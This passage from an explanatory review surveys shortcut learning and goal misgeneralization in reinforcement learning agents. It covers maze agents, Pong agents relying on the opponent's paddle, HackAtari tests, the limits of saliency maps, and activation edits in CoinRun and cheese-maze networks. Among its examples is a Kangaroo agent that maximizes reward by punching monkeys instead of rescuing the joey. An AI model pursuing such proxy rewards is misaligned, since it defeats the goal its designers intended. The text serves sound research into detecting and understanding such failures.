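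The chess-like scores mentioned earlier assume that the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

The 89.7% accuracy reported earlier means that the agents' preferences were largely consistent, because no set of scores could describe an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. This figure is an average over the extended set and leaves out near-ties.

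Shape usually influenced these preferences more than color did. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest, possibly because the maze walls were also black. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds, whereas one trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red objects.

Early goals had a clear lasting effect on individual agents. One that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Another trained on a different red object before the red cross. Training on the cross strengthened its preference for red but gave it only a weak preference for crosses. Psychologists call the same effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound later added to the light. Reversing the order of two goals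 that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change those ten numbers.

Each object is described by a list φ with ten entries, one for each color and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. The object's value to the agent is

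v = φ · S w

S is a ten-by-ten table called the saliency matrix. It determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of others. When the maze contains only this object, the probability that the agent reaches it before time runs out is

Π = e^v / (1 + e^v)

With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the proportions e^v₁ : e^v₂ : 1.

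The simulated training increases this objective:

J = Π + τ · h(Π), where h(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π)

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. The second is an entropy bonus, which is largest when Π is one half and so keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Each training step adds the gradient of J to w:

w ← w + (1 − τv) · Π(1 − Π) · Sᵀφ

The steps shrink to zero as v approaches 1/τ. Each training stage has 100 steps, and the second stage starts with the final w from the first.

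Brown and Young fitted τ = 0.698 and a starting value of −0.372 for every entry of w. With these values, "red" contributes −1.11 to an object's value before training and "cross" contributes −0.27. A red cross, for example, is therefore worth −1.38, and the agent has a 20% chance of reaching it. In the first step, (1 − τv) is 1.97 and Π(1 − Π) is 0.16, so their product is 0.315. Multiplying this by S Sᵀφ gives the change in each feature's value. The entries of S Sᵀφ are 4.10 for red and 8.47 for cross, so red gains 1.29 and cross gains 2.67.

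| Stage of training | Red | Cross | Value of a red cross | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.11 | −0.27 | −1.38 | 20% |
| After one step | 0.18 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 93% |
| After training settles | −0.19 | 1.63 | 1.43 | 81% |
| After training settles, if the agent first trained on a red diamond | 1.15 | 0.28 | 1.43 | 81% |

The figures are rounded. The first step overshoots 1/τ (1.43), and later steps bring the value back down. In a test with a blue cross and a red diamond, the model predicts that the agent from the third row reaches the cross 56% of the time, the diamond 12% and neither 32%.

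The last two rows show blocking. Both agents reach a red cross equally often, but the first relies mainly on its shape and the second mainly on its color. The second agent already valued red when it began training on the cross, so v started at −0.04 instead of −1.38 and had less far to rise. "Cross" therefore gained 0.99 instead of 1.90. The value of "cross" also started lower, because training on the diamond had reduced it from −0.27 to −0.71.

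S, τ and the starting value contain 57 fitted numbers in total, shared by all 298 agents. In 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties, the model correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when the researchers considered only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. Both figures come from the agents used for fitting, but the model did almost as well on held-out agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance.

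One simpler version of the model, which left out the first stage of training, did clearly worse than the full model. Another, which included both goals but not their order, did almost as well, so order matters less on average than the individual cases of blocking suggest.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

The saliency matrix shows that agents learn some features faster than others. One proposed explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Scrambling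 the digits reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling the photographs made almost no difference.

Gradient starvation occurs when learning one feature keeps a network from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss function. Under this loss, each example's gradient at the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once a feature that is learned quickly has raised p to 0.99, almost no gradient remains for learning a second feature.

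Formally, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. Pezeshki and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions that include a very wide network, that this happens when two features are coupled in training and one is stronger. They proposed penalizing large outputs to keep the network from becoming so confident based on one feature.

The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning, but in policy-gradient updates, the gradient of log π(aₜ | sₜ) also shrinks as the probability of the chosen action approaches 1. An agent that already finds every yellow line by color therefore has little left to learn from the line's shape. Brown and Young note that their blocking results are consistent with gradient starvation, though they did not measure their networks' gradients.

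*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term "gradient starvation" for a problem unrelated to one feature crowding out another. GRPO is a training method that compares several answers to the same question. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the comparison produces no gradient.

### Color in one maze, shape in the other

Simplicity might seem to favor color, and some experiments support this. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained three kinds of network on images in which color, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. All three relied overwhelmingly on color. The researchers argue that color takes less information to describe, so many more settings of a network's parameters produce a color rule than a shape rule.

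*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) reports the same preference in a reinforcement learning agent that learned to walk to the object a word named. In training, a made-up word such as "dax" always referred to a black pencil. In the test, the agent was given that word and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. After learning eight color words and eight shape words, it tended to choose by color. It chose by shape only after training on 20 shape words and no color words.

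This weakens one explanation for the shape preference in Brown and Young's mazes. They attribute it to a built-in tendency of convolutional networks, the usual type for images, citing Ritter and colleagues and Feinman and Lake's *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018). But Feinman and Lake's networks learned names based on shape, and Hill and colleagues point out that the training photographs in Ritter's study also come mostly from shape-based categories. Brown and Young's agents had no such training and started from random parameters.

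Which feature an agent follows probably depends more on the particular objects than on color and shape in general. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one of the paper's experiments, a network relied on the larger of two objects even when the smaller one predicted the label better. In the largest mazes of the original yellow-gem experiment, an object covered at most four pixels, too few to show much shape, while Brown and Young's objects were far larger.

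Size cannot be the whole explanation, because shapes were also visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze. The color channels better explain the result there. The yellow gem matched the target in both channels, while the red line matched it in only one, so the test favored color for a reason unrelated to how networks treat shape in general.

Brown and Young's fitted model also assigns learning rates of 8.9 to a cross, 4.8 to blue, 4.5 to red and 3.5 to a diamond, so shapes do not all rank above colors. For an agent trained on a red diamond, these values predict a slight preference for a red cross over a blue diamond, 35% to 29%. The same model can therefore produce choices by shape or by color. The two maze experiments also differed in network design and objects, and none of these studies changed one element at a time to find out which mattered most.

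It is unclear how far these results apply outside small mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that real images rarely contain pure colors, so a camera-based policy may not depend on a single color channel in the same way. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found that networks for everyday photographs relied mostly on shape, those for medical images on color, and those for satellite images on texture.

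Brown and Young used one training algorithm and one network design, and trained each agent with a single seed. In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so the model cannot represent an agent that seeks red crosses but not red objects or crosses in general. They fitted the saliency matrix to agents from the same kind of maze, so a designer with a new task would have to train and test many agents before the method could predict anything.

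## Pong: watching the opponent instead of the ball

In Pong, the misleading feature is the opponent. The two players move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen, and each tries to hit a ball past the other. The game ends when one player has 21 points. The usual score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

Most researchers use the version of Pong in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height reveals the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded both heights while an agent played at random and found a correlation of 0.996. The correlation may be weaker when the agent is strong, because a strong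 agent wins points with shots the opponent cannot reach.

An agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's is therefore usually in the right place to return the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue than the ball.

### A larger ball

Neuwirth and Riley had already run into the problem in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), though Delfosse and colleagues call it previously unknown. They wrote a version of Pong for an exhibit in which visitors would play against a trained agent. They programmed two opponents, one that always tracked the ball and one that tracked it only while it was approaching and otherwise moved up or down at random.

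Agents that trained against the first opponent often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. The agent that trained against the second had never scored more than 15 points after 10,000 rounds. But when the successful agents faced the second opponent or a person, they did no better than they would have by acting at random. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position.

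They then increased the ball's diameter from 2 pixels to 6. The resulting agent outscored all their others and played well enough to compete with people. As in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, size seems to have mattered, because a two-pixel ball is hard to find and the opponent's paddle, which follows it, is much easier to see.

### A hidden opponent and a still one

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the ordinary Atari game, where the agents averaged 16.4, above a human reference score of 14.6. The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible, although it still returned the ball. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, which is about −20.7 in the ordinary game. Agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, failed in the same way.

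In another version, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent hits it back. While the opponent waits, its paddle shows where the ball was, not where it is now. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a set of modified Atari games, reported that PPO agents' scores fell from 16.0 to −12.6 in this version. PPO agents trained against the still opponent from the start scored 18.1, so the change had not made the game too hard for PPO to learn.

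Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with more algorithms and with people who had just learned the game:

| Player | Ordinary opponent | Still opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN (a variant of DQN) | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN (a variant of DQN) | 19 | −18 |
| C51 (predicts a range of returns) | 5 | −13 |
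| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| PPO, seeing only the outlines of objects | 19 | 12 |
| IMPALA (an actor and a critic, trained on many games at once) | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

The people had played for about half an hour at most, while most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames, more than 900 hours at the game's normal speed. PPO's score against the still opponent was therefore close to a beginner's, but the beginners had improved slightly while PPO had lost 33 points.

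IMPALA lost only 3 points. The PPO agent that saw only outlines also kept a clear lead, although it could still see the opponent and had trained for only a fifth as long as the ordinary PPO agent. So the correlation makes the shortcut available, but not every agent learns to depend on it.

### What a saliency map measures

Before anyone hid the opponent, the agents seemed to base their moves on the right objects. Delfosse and colleagues made saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might expect from a player who understood the game.

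Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, describe one way to make such a map. They blur a small region of the current frame and measure how much the network's output changes:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen spot and fades around it. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so I′ is the original frame with one blurry patch. The network turns a list of numbers u, called logits, into action probabilities, and the score S is the sum of the squared changes in the logits. The researchers compute S at every fifth pixel across and down, and color the spots where it is high. They make a separate map for the critic from the change in its value estimate.

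To see how much this leaves out, suppose a network has only two actions, up and down, with logits of 2 and 0 for an unaltered frame.

| Blurred region | Logits (up, down) | Probability of "up" | Saliency S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | 88% | |
| Ball | 1, 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Opponent's paddle | 3, −1 | 98% | 1 |
| Score display | 3, 1 | 88% | 1 |

All three regions would be equally bright on the map, but blurring the ball makes "up" less likely, while blurring the paddle makes it more likely. Blurring the score display doesn't affect the agent's behavior, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits.

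Other saliency methods use gradients or cover whole objects, and some show the direction of the effect. But a map that highlights the opponent's paddle still doesn't show which property of the paddle the agent uses. A good player also watches the opponent's paddle, to aim the ball where the paddle can't reach. An agent that uses the paddle to aim can therefore produce much the same map as one that uses it to locate the ball.

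Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The saliency map showed that while the ball approached, the agent responded to little except its own paddle, and not even to the ball. After the winning shot, when neither paddle could change the outcome, it responded almost entirely to the ball. This suggested that the agent was not using the strategy the researchers thought they saw when they watched it play, which was to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top.

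They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, learning a precise series of moves that worked because the game was predictable. That may well be right, but they did not test it by changing the opponent. Their agent also had a memory of earlier frames, so it could still have had information about the ball when that part of the map was dark.

Saliency maps exposed a shortcut that researchers had planted. The researchers added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed the move an expert agent would probably make, and trained networks to imitate the expert. Control networks saw random hints. The two groups behaved alike, but in all three games the maps clearly showed which networks were using the hints. Of 31 students who watched a network of each kind play Breakout, 11 judged the control network's strategy more robust before seeing the maps, and 18 did afterward.

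The hints were easy to recognize as a shortcut because they had their own place on the screen and no legitimate use. A map that highlights the opponent's paddle raises no suspicion because the paddle is also useful for legitimate reasons.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents' behavior for which researchers cited a saliency map as evidence. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some of the claims could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

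Atrey and colleagues also tested the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The evidence for this claim is that good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and a map may light up around it. They edited the game to reflect the bricks from left to right, which moved the tunnel. The bright region did not move with it, even when they reflected the ball and paddle too. The agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general, though it may have learned something about one part of the wall.

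They also object that the game never produces a frame with a blurry patch, so the network's response to one may not reflect how it behaves in play. They recommend using a map to form a hypothesis and then changing the state of the game to test it.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is useful as exploratory evidence. It tracked what 30 agents attended to as they learned three custom versions of Pong. They attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and last to their own paddle. Their play improved at about the time they began attending to their own paddle. The early attention to the scores is a mild case of a policy responding to incidental features of the screen, as other policies do to timers and backgrounds.

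### A policy that people can read

Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong shortcut by building agents whose decisions people could follow. In a concept bottleneck, all information has to pass through concepts that a person can understand before it affects the output. Their agents choose each action in three steps:

1. An object detector turns the last few frames into a list of objects with properties such as type, position, size and color.
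2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them.
3. A decision tree picks the action by comparing these values with thresholds.

The researchers train a small neural network to do the third step, because networks are easier to train than trees, and then convert it into one. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. Across nine games, these agents did about as well as or better than ordinary deep agents, although in some games they needed extra rewards.

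In Pong, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball, so the researchers looked more closely at how the opponent moved. When they hid the opponent, the readable agents failed as badly as the deep ones. Reading the policy helped the researchers identify which feature to test, a step Déletang and colleagues had found hard, but reading a policy does not make it robust.

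Such an agent is also easy to correct. One could exclude only the distance between the two paddles, but the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects. The new agents scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against a hidden opponent. The second result is expected, because hiding something an agent never sees does not change its input. The score in the ordinary game shows that the agents had never needed the shortcut to earn the training reward.

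The researchers also tried leaving the opponent in and adding a reward for keeping the agent's paddle level with the ball. They report that these agents did not rely on the opponent either. This reward also made learning easier, since an untrained agent scored its first point after about 820 steps instead of 2,230.

Both corrections require someone to know what matters in the game. The agents also got information about objects from the game's memory, which is far more accurate than detecting them in an image. When the researchers simulated missed objects and position errors, versions that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned about as well in every game but one. A list of objects is not enough for some games, such as Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent also has to know the layout of the maze.

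### Testing agents on easier games

Blüml and colleagues looked for similar failures in other games. Earlier researchers usually tested agents on harder versions of games, where a lower score might only reflect the added difficulty. If a change makes a game easier, or at least no harder, a large drop in score suggests that the agent had not learned the game as intended.

The games' source code is proprietary, so the researchers changed values in the console's memory while a game was running. This gave them more than 224 variations of 33 games. They tested deep agents on 32 variations of 17 games, without further training. Some variations changed only colors, while others stopped the traffic on a road or removed enemies.

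The researchers also asked people to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each person practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each, in that order. Of the 160 participants, 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had not finished, had stopped playing or had technical problems. One passage in the paper gives 134 without explanation, but the final dataset has 128.

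To compare players, the researchers calculated how much each one's lead over random play changed:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

For the still opponent in Pong, this gives −85% for PPO, −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people. The percentage can exaggerate small differences. People gained only 3 points, which is a 55% increase because they had started only about 5 points above random play.

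People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. Most deep agents did much worse in most of the variations. Even IMPALA lost more than 50% in 10 of the 15 games.

The design favors the human players in two ways. They always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results do not show how often agents fail when a game becomes easier.

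Across all 32 variations, IMPALA's average score stayed above that of expert human players despite its large losses, because it often scored far higher than they did in the ordinary games. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, its score fell about 75%, from 303 to 76, but expert humans score only 30.5 in the ordinary game. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method made it more robust, but they did not test which part of the method was responsible.

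Agents that received objects instead of raw pixels generally lost less performance. Color changes had little effect on them, and the concept-bottleneck agents lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops.

The paper's title is broader than its results. A footnote limits "intelligence" to adapting to simplified versions of a task. Each agent in the study had learned a single game from scratch, while the people had a lifetime of experience with moving objects and games. The results are about agents trained this way and do not measure the abilities of current AI in general.

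### Shortcut, confusion or missing skill

Blüml and colleagues take the drops as evidence that agents consistently learn shortcuts. But an agent may also fail because the screen looks unfamiliar, or because it never needed a skill that the easier game requires.

In Kangaroo, PPO seems to have lacked a skill rather than followed a spurious feature. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. When the researchers removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while people's scores rose from about 460 to 2,431. Delfosse and colleagues report in the first HackAtari paper that punching monkeys earned about 4.5 times as much as rescuing the joey in the original game. An agent that stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys was therefore maximizing its reward, and it failed without the monkeys because it had never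 learned to climb.

The color changes in Breakout are harder to interpret. PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, but it was 413 when all the bricks turned red, so unfamiliar colors alone do not explain the drop. The agent may rely on a spurious feature, the brightness of the ball or paddle, or the network may have had trouble detecting them after the change.

The case for a shortcut is strongest in Pong. The decision tree shows directly that the concept-bottleneck agents, at least, rely on the opponent. The deep agents' failure against an invisible opponent is weak evidence on its own, because they had never seen a screen with only one paddle. Their failure against a still opponent is better evidence, because everything remains visible. Neuwirth and Riley's second opponent was visible and kept moving, yet their agents also failed against it.

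Even these versions produce combinations of ball and paddle positions that rarely or never occurred in training, so the agent may simply be confused. Scores alone cannot distinguish confusion from reliance on the opponent's paddle, but the agent's movements could. A tester could make the opponent's paddle replay its movements from an earlier game, regardless of where the ball is. An agent that relies on the paddle should follow it to the wrong height, while a confused agent should follow neither the paddle nor the ball. Such tests are becoming easier to build. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit their rules and objects directly. Researchers could also edit the network's internal activity instead of the game.

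## Looking inside networks that play CoinRun and solve mazes

A neural network turns an observation into an action through a series of layers. Each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. In the convolutional networks that play these games, the activations form grids called channels, and each cell corresponds to a region of the screen. One channel might have high values wherever there is a coin, and another wherever there is an enemy. Researchers can record these numbers and overwrite them while the network runs.

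### Present or used

A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the direction of the cheese in a maze, from a layer's activations. If the probe is accurate on new data, the information is present in the layer. To learn whether the network uses that information, researchers have to edit the activations and see whether the agent acts differently.

Suppose a mouse has to choose between going up and going right, and its network has only two activations, A and B. A is +1 if the cheese is up and −1 if it is to the right. B is +1 if the corner is up and −1 if it is to the right. The mouse goes up whenever 0 × A + 2 × B is positive. In training the cheese is always in the corner, so A and B are always equal.

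| Activation | Accuracy of a probe for the cheese's direction, in training mazes | Effect of flipping the activation's sign |
|---|---|---|
| A (tracks the cheese) | 100% | None |
| B (tracks the corner) | 100% | The mouse goes the other way |

Both probes are perfectly accurate but misleading. The probe on B actually detects the corner, which would become obvious if someone moved the cheese. The probe on A would stay perfectly accurate even then, although the mouse ignores A completely.

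*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, warns that a model may not use the information a probe detects, and that the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with its target. A probe for a word's part of speech, for example, may be picking up how common the word is. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) demonstrates the first problem. When the researchers altered features that only the probe relied on, the probe's output changed but the model's behavior did not. Altering features that the probe and the model shared changed both the output and the behavior.

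### Buzzsaws, enemies and coins

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The agent had no memory and saw one 64-by-64-pixel frame at a time, yet it failed only about one level in 200. Since the only reward was for the coin, the critic's estimate was roughly the probability that the agent would finish the level.

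The researchers calculated how much each activation in the third of the network's five convolutional layers contributed to that estimate. If a is the layer's activations and F(a) is the resulting estimate, the contributions are

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

The integral averages the estimate's sensitivity to each activation as all the activations increase from zero to their actual values. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the full difference between the estimate and its baseline.

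To condense the layer's 32 channels, the researchers gathered contributions from a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They labeled each pattern by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One responded to coins, one to buzzsaws and one to enemies moving left.

These features explained some of the agent's mistakes. In one failed level, a passing enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent moved too far right to avoid the buzzsaw. In another level, the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because a yellow-brown curve in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature.

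These were hand-picked cases, explained after the fact. Editing gave a proper test. If the buzzsaw feature does what its label suggests, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave the rest of its play alone. With v as the feature's direction among the channels, the researchers changed the next layer's weights so that it received

a − (v · a / ‖v‖²) v

in place of a. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

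| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were highly specific, although failures involving right-moving enemies also rose in the third row, perhaps because enemies can turn around. But the edits didn't fully blind the agent to buzzsaws. Removing the buzzsaw feature produced only about 39% of the increase in failures caused by making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network evidently had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

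Hilton and colleagues did not remove the coin feature to test its effect. The researchers who later moved the coin also ran this published network in their altered levels, and it ignored the coin as their own agents had. So a network can contain a readable coin feature, and its critic can respond to that feature, even when the agent does not go after coins.

Part of the reason is that the contributions explain the critic's estimate, not the actor's choices. Hilton and colleagues had pointed out another difficulty, which is that a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of ordinary levels. If the estimate should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions give the same estimate until the coin moves. A wall without a coin then raises the estimate by 1 in the first version and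 lowers it by 1 in the second.

Removing the coin feature in ordinary levels would probably not have exposed the problem either, because an agent that runs right reaches the coin anyway. An edit is most informative in levels where the candidate features would lead to different behavior.

### More levels, more readable features

When the researchers trained the agent on only 100 levels, they could make little sense of its features. The critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained, and the features responded to irrelevant background objects. The researchers then varied the number of levels, training two networks for each number. Two researchers separately judged whether each feature consistently tracked the same objects and affected the estimate in a sensible way. The table shows averages.

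| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Hilton and colleagues proposed the "diversity hypothesis" that readable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun rearranges its objects in every game level but keeps their appearance and the rules fixed. The researchers found readable features mainly in the layer that locates objects, as the hypothesis predicts.

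The trend is clear, but the measurements are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable, while the other judged only 8.75% readable. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed obvious. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Finding features that people can interpret in a network does not guarantee that the policy relies on the intended one. In CoinRun, the layout changed from level to level during training, but the coin was always at the end, so a policy could succeed by learning to reach the end of the level instead of learning to seek the coin.

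### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the top right corner.

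Before opening the network, the researchers looked for a pattern in its behavior. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they called the decision square. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression using three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

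- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The first mattered most: removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others left accuracy above 81%. The effect of the third is surprising, because only the number of steps should matter to a mouse that cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby attracts the mouse. When they repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, the third distance had a less consistent effect, which disappeared in three networks and reversed in one.

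They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells. They identified 11 channels by eye whose activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether the mouse used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

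A finer measure gave weaker evidence that the 11 channels track the cheese. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's position in that maze was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. So the original 11 channels do respond to the cheese's position, but much of their influence seems to come from something else. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

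### One number out of 32,768

In one edit, the researchers changed a single activation by setting one cell of channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze instead of the cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path there. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step probabilities, not success rates. A mouse that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without an error only about 3% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track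 cheese outside these channels.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the layer's activations for a maze with and without cheese and computed the difference. Subtracting this difference while the mouse was running made it much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference had no effect. The researchers also compared activations for a maze and a version whose path reached higher into the top right. Adding that difference drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. The effect of an edit in one direction therefore does not reliably predict the effect of the opposite edit.

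### A channel that means "up"

The 11 channels show that the mouse can locate the cheese, which makes its frequent trips to the corner harder to explain. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a blog post about the same network, examines the last convolutional layer for an explanation. When the total activation of channel 121 was high in training-like mazes, the cheese was almost always up from the mouse, and the mouse went up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time when the total was high, but this usually took it toward the corner instead of the cheese.

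This channel's effect on the mouse is closer to "go up" than to "the cheese is up", though a probe trained on ordinary mazes could have given it the second label. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse found the cheese 40% of the time normally and 52% of the time with the channel set to zero.

This confirms that the channel influences the mouse, but it is not a repair. Going up was rarely useful in the test mazes, so weakening any upward push should help. The post also does not explain why the channel becomes active along the route to the corner.

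### Keys and boxes

An agent with several goals does not always have a separate set of channels for each object. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. Probes could identify the current target with up to 99.3% accuracy. Some channels in the first layer specialized in one kind of object, but later layers used the same channels for all of them, at different strengths.

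In a maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time. This seems to be because activations are strongly negative in areas the agent still has to visit and rise toward zero as it collects things. Raising them all makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. Subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key 52% of the time, which this account does not explain.

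According to the thesis summary, such edits may work through a different pathway from the one the network normally uses. Setting activations to zero in selected areas is better evidence, because zero is within their normal range. After this change, the agent avoided those areas every time, even though no wall blocked them.

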